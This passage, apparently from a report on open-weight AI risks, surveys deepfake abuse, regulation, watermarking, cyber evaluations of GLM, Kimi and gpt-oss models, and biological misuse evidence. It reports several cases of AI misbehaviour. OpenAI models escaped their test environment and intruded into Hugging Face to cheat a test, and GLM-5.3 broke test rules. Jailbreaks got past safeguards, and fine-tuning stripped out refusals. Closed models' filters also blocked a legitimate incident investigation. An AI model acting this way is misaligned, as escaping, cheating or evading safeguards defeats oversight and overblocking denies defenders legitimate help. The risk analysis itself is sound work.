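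The scandal also affects the choice of baseline. An open image model would appear to add little risk compared with Grok as it was in early January, but much more compared with Grok with working safeguards. The second comparison is usually better for a release decision because regulators can force a closed service to improve. However, it would understate the risk from closed services if regulators routinely took months to act.

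How much open weights add to the harm also depends on who is misusing the model. The IWF has seen offenders on the dark web warn each other against cloud services such as Grok, and some forums ban people who use them, because the provider might identify its users. For these offenders a closed service is not a substitute, so open weights add a great deal. A teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate is more likely to use an app than to install a model. Open weights may still contribute in that case, because the app's operator may be running an open-weight model on its own server. Operators rarely disclose which model they use, so nobody knows how much of the harm from "nudify" apps, which produce fake nudes from ordinary photographs, depends on open weights.

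### Voice and video in fraud and politics

The evidence against open models is much weaker for other deepfakes. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million to criminals after a video call with deepfakes of the company's finance chief and other colleagues. Investigators have not publicly identified the software. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake recording of a party leader discussing election fraud spread. It is not known who made it or which tool they used.

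In one of the few deepfake cases where the tool is known, the tool was closed. Before New Hampshire's primary election in January 2024, thousands of voters received a phone call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. The man who made the recording said he had used ElevenLabs, a commercial service, which suspended the account responsible after the calls had gone out.

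Commercial services were not a strong barrier to misuse. Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning products in 2025 and found that four had no meaningful technical check that the speaker had consented. As long as that is true, an open voice model adds little for a fraudster who needs one convincing call, but more for a gang that makes thousands of calls and would otherwise lose its accounts with commercial services. Microsoft had an experience similar to that of Runway and Stability AI with VibeVoice, an open speech model it published in August 2025. It disabled the code repository within weeks because people were using the model in ways it had not intended, but others had already made copies.

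### Hosting sites, payment firms and app stores

Model-hosting sites cannot recall a model, but they can make it harder to find. After the LAION discovery, Thiel advised legitimate sites to stop offering old versions of Stable Diffusion, according to Fortune (2023). Runway removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024, days after a researcher asked why it was still there. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Runway called this a "planned deprecation". Other sites kept their copies, and somebody evidently uploaded the model to Hugging Face again. Within months, users were downloading it from there more than 3 million times a month, according to Hawkins and colleagues.

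Sites have had more success with rules they enforce before publication. Civitai prohibits photorealistic depictions of minors, and Hawkins and colleagues found no variants designed to produce them. The site reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for CSAM. Its rules on adults were weaker at the time. It banned sexual images of real people but allowed variants that could produce them, as long as the sample pictures on the page were not explicit. Hugging Face prohibited publishing content without the consent of the people depicted, but it hosted nearly 200 of the deepfake variants in the study.

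A small number of people make many of the variants. On Civitai, 2,804 users had uploaded the 34,439 celebrity models, and one of them had uploaded 975. Banning the busiest uploaders would therefore remove a large part of the supply, at least until they opened new accounts.

Payment companies can pressure a site that ignores its critics. In May 2025 Civitai lost its card processor, which objected to AI-generated sexual content, and within days the site banned all models of real people. Civitai also cited new laws, so the loss of the processor may not have been the only reason. In July, 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. The ban made the models harder to find and stopped Civitai users from tipping the people who made them, but copies still existed.

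App stores can also restrict access to deepfake tools. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, reported finding 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's App Store that could digitally undress people in photographs. Both companies then removed some of them. Removing apps helps against casual abuse, because most people who want a fake nude will not install a model themselves. It does not stop those who do, and an operator can still offer the same service on a website.

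### Laws against images and laws against tools

In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it depicts. The Act applies however the image was made, so victims do not have to show which model produced it. But it does not forbid making and keeping an image, or distributing a model that can make one. The 48 hours also begin only after the victim finds the image and reports it. It is too early to tell whether the Act has reduced the number of images in circulation.

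In the United States, prosecutors can charge people who produce AI-generated CSAM, although a district court has ruled that the constitution may protect purely private possession of it. No federal law explicitly criminalises the models themselves, according to the IWF's March 2026 report.

Britain has gone further and criminalised tools as well as images. Sharing an intimate deepfake without consent became an offence in January 2024, and creating one became an offence in early 2026. A separate offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, covers models made or adapted to produce CSAM, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. The bill behind it also covered possessing and supplying such models. This lets the police act against someone who has a specialised model but no images. A general-purpose model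 such as Stable Diffusion is different because it has many lawful uses and its developer did not build it to produce abuse material.

Honest developers could also break British law by testing whether their own model can produce CSAM, so the government has introduced a power for designated bodies such as the IWF to do this testing.

Platforms in Britain have duties too. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned them that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading. One way is to compare uploads with hashes of images that victims have reported. This works for images from any model, but it can't catch an image until someone has reported it.

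European Union negotiators agreed in May 2026 to add a ban on "nudification" systems to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The agreed text covers systems that produce CSAM or intimate images of identifiable people without consent, and gives companies until 2 December 2026 to comply. It is too recent for there to be evidence of its effect. The ban should be easier to enforce against apps and websites with a known operator than against anonymous people who share modified models. Separate EU legislation to criminalise AI-generated CSAM in every member state was still under negotiation in March, and in October the IWF again urged the EU to act.

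### Watermarks when users control the model

A watermark is a pattern, usually invisible to people, that software adds to an image so that a detector can later recognise it as AI-generated. A closed service can add one to every image before the user receives it. Stable Diffusion's original code also added a watermark, but as a separate step after the model had produced the image, so users who ran the code themselves could delete that step and get the same image without the watermark.

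Developers can instead train a model so that the watermark is part of every image it generates. There is then no separate watermarking step to delete, but a user with the weights can fine-tune the model until the mark disappears. Such a watermark will help identify images made by people who do not know about it or do not bother to remove it. It is much less likely to work against a determined offender, who can also use an older model without a watermark.

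Cameras and image services can attach a provenance label, which is a signed record of where a picture came from and how people have edited it. The signature makes the record hard to forge, but anyone can remove the record, for example by taking a screenshot. A news agency can use these labels to prove that its photographs are genuine. But a picture without a label could be either a deepfake made on a private computer or an ordinary photograph from an old phone.

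## GLM-5.2: the same model in cyberattack and cyberdefence

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. Within about a month, the British and American governments had both measured how well the model could attack computer systems, and Hugging Face had used it to investigate an attack on its own systems. Attack and defence require much the same skills, because criminals and security teams look for the same flaws. A developer therefore cannot easily remove the harmful ability without losing the useful one.

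### AISI's two tests

In July, AISI compared GLM-5.2 and another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models. It gave each model 70 narrow tasks testing skills such as finding flaws in software or solving cryptographic puzzles. Of these, 18 suit a person with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years and 8 need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and its score was its success rate averaged across all attempts and tasks.

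AISI also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 computers. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 successive steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and its score was the average number of steps it completed, so partial attacks counted.

AISI measured GLM-5.2's lag behind closed models by finding a closed model with a similar score and counting the months between the two releases. On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. On the simulated network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

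DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the narrow tasks. On the network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the most capable model even when it was released. AISI's headline figure of four to seven months therefore describes GLM-5.2 better than it describes V4-Pro. In earlier internal tests, open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind.

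The open-weight models were also cheaper. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per task | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| Average cost per task | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |
| One network run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46; V4-Pro: $1.19 |

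These are the developers' advertised prices, and AISI used other hosts for the open-weight models. At these prices, an attacker could run V4-Pro about 71 times on the network for the cost of one run with Opus. The extra runs would help if V4-Pro failed through bad luck, but not if some step was beyond its ability.

### What the tests leave out

The simulated network had no defenders or defensive software, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. Its builders had also made sure that the attack could be completed. A good score therefore shows that a model could threaten a small, neglected network, but it is much weaker evidence that the model could threaten a bank with a security team on duty.

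Other features of the test make open-weight models look weaker than they are. AISI did little to tune its prompts and software to them, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly as a result. A criminal group could spend weeks on such tuning. When a model stalled partway through the network, AISI could not tell whether it lacked the skill for the next step or had lost track of a long plan. Better software around the model might fix the second problem without changing the weights.

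AISI considers the network result weaker evidence than the results on narrow tasks because it has only a few simulated networks. It also notes that GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in cyber ability that AISI had measured. The July results could not show how soon an open-weight model would match those advances.

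### Kimi K3 and its successor

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 got closer. AISI tested it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, shortly before Moonshot published the weights in July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results on The Last Ones and ExploitBench. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning each of 41 known flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser into an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to attack a computer.

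| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws that gave full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average steps on The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

The 76 per cent and GLM-5.2's zero come from The Decoder's account of the evaluation, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The agencies switched off the closed models' filters to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer could not have obtained the results in the last column.

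Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one run out of ten, while the two best closed models succeeded in six and seven. This success is hard to see in its average of 17 steps, because the other nine runs averaged only about 15. If the true success rate is one in ten and the runs are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). On a real network, a failed attempt might alert the defenders and cause the next one to fail.

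The security company Irregular also found Kimi K3 more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long attacks. GLM-5.2 had solved none of the challenges in one of the company's test suites, and Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* calls Kimi K3's results there "a meaningful improvement". But Kimi K3 had no verified solutions on a harder suite.

Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security, according to UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. On one of the networks, which had antivirus software running on every machine, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the full attack in three out of ten runs, at about $42 per success, according to Faisal's *Open-Weight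 Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports two successes in ten runs for Mythos 5. A difference of one run is too small to rank the models, but the result weakens the objection that open-weight models succeed only against unprotected networks.

### Which requests the models refuse

SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risk, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks it was given. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the same test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

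The American government's results are more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes two refusal tests. In the first, CAISI sent the model 30 requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, and it refused most of them. In the second, CAISI asked the model to develop exploits in ten ExploitBench tasks without stating such a purpose, and it never refused. SaferAI's tasks were probably more like those in the second test. GLM-5.2 seems to detect malicious intent when users state it, but careful criminals will not state it.

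Anthropic staff tested the next version, GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and chose the techniques, so independent tests would be more convincing. Other closed models have done worse than Claude. The Next Web reports that the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of ways to get past the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, though xAI and Google can still repair those safeguards.

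CAISI did not remove GLM-5.2's refusals, although a private user could, so it calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

### Why estimates of the lag differ

In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by six to seven months, a longer lag than AISI estimated for the narrow tasks. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, based the estimate on GLM-5.3's score on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability.

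| Source | Open-weight model | What the source measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Several cyber benchmarks combined | 4 months |
| Lee and Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Index of cyber ability | 6–7 months |
| UK AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three better-protected networks | 4–5 months |

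Part of the disagreement comes from the tasks. GLM-5.2 lagged by more on the 32-step network task than on the narrow tasks, perhaps because slightly lower reliability at each step compounds into a much larger gap. The choice of release date can also add weeks to the measured lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro was four months behind Mythos 5 when Moonshot first offered it as a service, and five months behind when people could download it.

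The method of matching models matters most when closed models improve in jumps. Suppose the best closed model released in February scores 40, a new one released in April scores 70, and an open-weight model released in August scores 41. Matching the open-weight model to the closed model with the closest score gives a lag of six months. Matching it to the first closed model that scored at least as high gives a lag of four months. The second method would also give a lag of four months if the open-weight model had scored 69, although it would be far more capable. Reports of a lag in months should therefore include the scores used to calculate it.

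Developers can also train for the tests. Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks during training and reported a score of 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws. This was higher than the scores of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That result alone would suggest no lag. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 and found that it completed some multi-stage attacks but broke the rules of other tests to get correct answers. Answers obtained by cheating are little evidence of whether the model could have solved the problems.

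The Decoder suggests that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker in cybersecurity than in general ability. Closed developers' filters block advanced cyber requests, so a rival that trains on a closed model's answers would get few answers to them. This is plausible for Kimi K3, if Moonshot did distil American models, but it does not fit GLM-5.2, which CAISI found to be four months behind in cybersecurity and six months behind overall.

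### Hugging Face's investigation

OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models caused the July intrusion at Hugging Face while being evaluated. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) explains that the models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face to cheat on the test.

Hugging Face's staff had to work out what the attacker had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first sent the material to leading closed models through commercial APIs, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The filters could not distinguish a company investigating an attack from a criminal planning one. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines, and it helped them reconstruct the sequence of events, identify which passwords and access keys the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. According to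 Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this took hours instead of the usual days, and no stolen credentials left the company's systems.

Hugging Face estimated the time saved itself, and its business depends on open models. But the filters did block an investigator with a legitimate purpose, and speed matters while stolen passwords still work. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on closed models. It advises other companies to choose a capable model before an attack and prepare to run it themselves.

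The OECD's test also requires a comparison with other ways to get the same benefit. A closed developer could give verified security teams a version of its model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak already give selected defenders early access to strong models. A model from such a programme could have done much of the analysis, but Hugging Face would still have had to send its log to another company. The programme also would not help a team that applied during an attack and waited a week for approval. GLM-5.2 therefore had a real marginal benefit in this case, but that benefit would shrink if closed developers approved defenders in advance.

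The security firms Graphistry and Semgrep also found that GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at two defensive tasks, investigating incidents and finding flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Uren argues that models like GLM-5.2 fill a gap left by American developers and that the United States should not ban them outright. But he expects that open-weight models will soon be capable of an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face.

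Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues more broadly that a defensive system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a hospital cannot adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week. They disagree largely about how quickly defenders can apply what they learn.

### Firefox and the patch gap

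Software companies often publish a security fix in their public code before users receive it in an update. During this interval, known as the patch gap, the fix can reveal a flaw that remains open on users' computers. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit this gap. They worked in an offline copy of the relevant systems and gave the model only information that was public when each version of the Firefox browser came out.

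GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit for each of the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. An attacker could have used these exploits to read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious web page. Each took no more than 48 hours and about $1,000 of computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. No company that hosted the model, including Z.ai, intervened. The exploits for the latest versions also relied on a flaw that nobody had published. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Firefox's developer, Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October.

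The $1,000 figure excludes most of the startup cost. Epoch AI spent over $100,000 on the Firefox research, including experiments and building a realistic test environment. A newcomer might have to repeat some of that work, while an experienced group could spread its cost over many attacks. Epoch AI also spent about $100,000 trying to attack Chrome in a similar way and failed. Ament and colleagues do not consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe from better prompts or newer open-weight models.

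Closed models had already shown the same ability. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox fixes. It also built 8 from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. The Firefox result is not comparable with GLM-5.3's six out of six, because Anthropic counted individual fixes and Epoch AI counted Firefox versions, each of which may contain several fixes. GLM-5.3 made this ability more widely available, because anyone could download it, while Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners.

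### How much time the lag gives defenders

AISI argues that defenders can use the lag to find and repair flaws, and Project Glasswing is the main example. Fasano and colleagues say the project's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before GLM-5.3 appeared about five months later.

After someone finds a flaw, a programmer has to write and test a fix, the company has to release it, and users have to install it. Each published fix may also show attackers where to look. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how Mozilla had used the model to strengthen Firefox by May. GLM-5.3 could still attack six later versions. Mozilla ordinarily keeps detailed bug reports private for several months, but the changes to Firefox's public code remain visible.

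Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. Suppose programmers publish fixes at an even rate and each fix goes into the next weekly update. A fix published on any of the first five days would give an attacker at least 48 hours before the update, so about 71 per cent of fixes (5 ÷ 7) would be exposed to an exploit that takes two days to build. If the exploit took 12 hours to build, the share would be 93 per cent (6.5 ÷ 7). Many fixes take longer to reach users because they go through a test version first, and some users are slow to install updates.

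A lag of several months is therefore long enough to repair many flaws in advance, but it does not solve the problem of fixes that take days to reach users. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and releasing them faster. Both measures help protect against attacks that use either closed or open-weight models. They are harder to carry out for open-source projects, whose code is public, and for organisations with old equipment that is hard to update.

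The number of fixes is also growing. Uren's newsletter reports that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, disclosed 442 flaws over three days in July. AI tools probably found them, though this is unconfirmed. A small organisation may struggle to install so many updates even if every fix is available. Access to the best defensive tools is also uneven. *a year to fix security*, a post on the programmer's blog jyn.dev, credits Glasswing and Daybreak with much good work but notes that both became commercial products after their initial funding.

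The strongest closed models have moved ahead again. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken through its hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, in every completed run. The network was well secured and had no deliberately planted way in, but nobody was defending it, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed this network. If open-weight models remain four to seven months behind, one could match the result in the first half of 2027. By then, defenders would need to have strengthened even networks that are already much better protected than The Last Ones.

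Developers can lengthen the preparation time a little by delaying the release of a model's weights. According to Axios, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, and gave selected security partners access in the meantime. A browser company can release two updates in that time, but a hospital may need more than two weeks to install one.

### Attacks on record

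Evidence of actual attacks is harder to interpret than test results. The best-documented large case involved a closed model, Anthropic's Claude. In autumn 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to run an espionage campaign. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes it as the first large-scale campaign conducted "almost entirely by AI". Anthropic could investigate because the attackers' requests passed through its own service, and it banned their accounts.

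State attackers have used open-weight models too. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware called LameHug, which relied on a Qwen model, and linked it with moderate confidence to the Russian group APT28. The malware used the model through Hugging Face's online service, so a host could have cut off its access. That would not have been possible if the attackers had run a private copy.

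In a more recent case, it is less clear whether the attackers used an open-weight model. In August 2026, Axios reported that attackers had used "open-source AI agents" against Taiwan's government, but did not name the model. The term may refer only to the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, which can also work with a closed model. Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cyber services to the US government, describes what may be the same campaign and attributes it to suspected Chinese actors.

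Counting such cases would not show whether open or closed models cause more harm, because misuse of a private copy is much less likely to be discovered. Even with the full log of the attacking model's actions, Hugging Face's staff could not tell at first whether it was open or closed.

Some observers doubt that AI has changed attacks as much as the tests suggest. Sceptics quoted in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several cyber tests, yet GPT-5.5's public release did not lead to a catastrophe. *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, 2026) reported in September that criminals were using AI for phishing, copying websites and parts of some attacks, but that the use of previously unknown flaws had not increased. Many criminals still earn enough from years-old flaws that victims have never fixed.

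The following month, a wave of serious flaws became public, which some people called "Black October". In response, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert reconsidered the cyber risks of open models in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He describes the wave as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise, but regards the strain on emergency responders as a sign that "the system" was working. A disclosure often means that a defender has found a flaw, and it is not itself an attack, so the number of disclosures cannot show whether attackers or defenders are gaining more from these models. Ament and colleagues make no claim about the overall balance either.

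## gpt-oss: testing for misuse before the weights are published

Before publishing the gpt-oss weights on 5 August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then considered whether the resulting risk was acceptable. By contrast, AISI and CAISI published their tests of GLM-5.2 in July 2026, weeks after Z.ai had released the weights, so the results could not affect the release.

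Before gpt-oss, OpenAI had not released the weights of a language model since GPT-2 in 2019. The larger version of gpt-oss has 117 billion weights and fits on one server chip with 80 GB of memory. The smaller has 21 billion and runs on a computer with 16 GB. According to Özcan and colleagues, OpenAI postponed the release in July, citing safety concerns.

### The release decision

OpenAI uses an internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, to judge when a model's abilities could contribute to severe harm. In biology, a model reaches the "High" level if it could give novices meaningful help, beyond what they can already get, in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the unmodified model was below High in all three areas the policy covers: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

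That result covered only the model as OpenAI had made it, and anyone would be able to fine-tune the published weights. OpenAI therefore also asked whether attackers could raise gpt-oss to High in biology or cybersecurity. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and concluded that they could not. OpenAI also asked whether publishing the model would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology, and concluded after testing rival models that it would not.

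### How OpenAI simulated an attacker

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* assumes a skilled attacker with good data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI simulated this attacker using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training reinforces behaviour that scores well. It first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model kept its general abilities. OpenAI then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles. It has not released either version.

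| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the extra training | Large gains on many tests, partly because the model stopped refusing | Slight gains, within the margin of error |
| Compared with o3, a closed OpenAI model below High | One point ahead on one of OpenAI's tests and behind on the others; about equal on outside tests | No better on any test |
| Compared with rival open models | Usually the most capable, often by a small margin | OpenAI made no comparison |

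The biology version answered written questions well but did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests, in which the model averaged 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's updated R1.

Without hints, both the cyber version and o3 failed every simulated network. Many of the cyber version's failures had little to do with security, such as mismanaging time, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them at least once. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failures on a live network might alert its owner.

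OpenAI compared a version of gpt-oss fine-tuned to be as dangerous as possible with DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models that it had not fine-tuned. This makes gpt-oss look riskier relative to the others, which strengthens the finding that it added little risk. The tests are less reliable as a measure of how dangerous gpt-oss could become. OpenAI acknowledges that it used small training sets and fairly simple software, and that an attacker might gain more by restoring the biology texts it had filtered out of the training data. Attackers will also be able to use methods invented after 2025, because the weights will still be available.

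Three outside reviewers examined the method: SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as highly urgent. One result was a new test based on laboratory procedures that are not on the internet. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI made the release decision without external oversight. This is fair, since the reviewers had no power to stop the release.

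### The threshold and the comparison

OpenAI needed only the absolute threshold to assess cybersecurity risk. It had judged o3 to be well below High, and gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, even after being trained for misuse.

In biology, OpenAI applied the High threshold and then compared the model with existing open models as a second test. A model below High could still have failed the second test if it was far more capable than anything people could already download, so the comparison made the decision stricter, at least in principle. But OpenAI's models were already close to the threshold. Less than three weeks before the release, OpenAI had classed ChatGPT Agent, a closed model that can use a browser and other tools, as High in biology as a precaution.

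OpenAI also used the same threshold for gpt-oss as for its closed models. This is partly reasonable, because a model that is safe without special safeguards does not become dangerous by losing them. But if OpenAI has underestimated the risks of a closed model, it can add safeguards later, which it cannot do for copies of gpt-oss that people have already downloaded. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers set lower thresholds for extra caution with open-weight models.

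When OpenAI began comparing gpt-oss with other open models, its main rival was DeepSeek's R1. During the work, Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 and Alibaba released Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI found that these models had advanced far enough that gpt-oss would not significantly raise the level of capability among open models. The same weights might have looked riskier a few weeks earlier. OpenAI's conclusion therefore depended partly on models from two companies that had not published comparable tests.

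This would be a serious problem if every developer relied on the comparison alone. Suppose three developers have each trained a model that scores 70 on a test of dangerous biology. The best published model scores 50, and each developer will tolerate an increase of only 5, so none of them can publish. If a fourth developer, which does no testing, then publishes a model that also scores 70, the other three can publish too, because their models would no longer raise the highest published score.

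Those three decisions may be sensible, since withholding the models would no longer prevent much harm. But they leave the important decision to the least careful developer. A threshold of 60 would have stopped all four releases if every developer had accepted it. OpenAI's study recommends considering absolute risk as well, to avoid the boiling frog effect. Both tests gave the same result for gpt-oss, so it is unclear from the release which one OpenAI would follow if a model reached High after its rivals had done so.

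### Which developers followed

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* examines the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released between January and October 2025, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5. Only OpenAI reported testing what happens when someone tampers with the weights, though the other developers may have run tests without publishing them. Özcan and colleagues add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss and presented no comparable evaluation.

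Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, published a similar assessment of its Inkling models in July 2026. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal tests, a fine-tuning study to find the models' worst-case abilities, and early access for four outside organisations. One of them, FAR.AI, tested for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

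Thinking Machines Lab concluded, mainly by comparing Inkling with existing open-weight models, that it was unlikely to add material risk beyond theirs. The company calls such a finding "important but not sufficient", and also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use. This is useful because an attacker may find one model easier to misuse than another with the same test score.

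Z.ai helped write the November 2026 framework that recommends this kind of worst-case testing. The framework came too late for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, so Z.ai's next release will better indicate whether the company follows its own advice.

### Evidence on biological misuse

Two studies from January 2024 found little added risk from the language models of the time. RAND, an American research institute, asked teams to plan a biological attack, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI asked 100 biologists and students questions about creating a biological threat and let some of them use GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 gave slightly more accurate answers, but the difference could have been due to chance.

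On this evidence, the OECD reasonably described biological misuse as speculative, but by 2025 developers were becoming more worried. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes warnings from three of them that year. Google expected that a revision of Gemini within months might reach the company's critical level for helping novices. Anthropic turned on stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons capable of mass harm. OpenAI also took a precaution with ChatGPT Agent.

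The gpt-oss tests provide more direct evidence than these warnings. In one test, all the models, including the open rivals, appeared able to give relevant written information about every stage of creating a biological threat. In another, they all did worse than experts at correcting laboratory procedures.

Knowing the right answer also doesn't mean being able to do the laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks. About 5 per cent of those with language models completed the core tasks, compared with 7 per cent of those with only the internet. The group with language models did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but the differences were not statistically significant. Only about nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. Its results are also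 weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

The evidence has therefore changed much more on what models know than on whether they help a novice in a laboratory. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* observes that British and American government testing institutes and leading developers treat a major biological, chemical or cyber attack using AI as a credible concern.

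Anthropic and OpenAI could add filters and monitoring to their own services. But if open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months in biology, as they recently have in general ability, then by about the end of 2025 people could download models that know as much biology as the closed models of mid-2025.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

Fine-tuning easily removes refusals because the underlying knowledge stays in the model. O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI, AISI and Oxford University, tried to prevent models from learning dangerous material in the first place, so that an attacker would have to train them on it.

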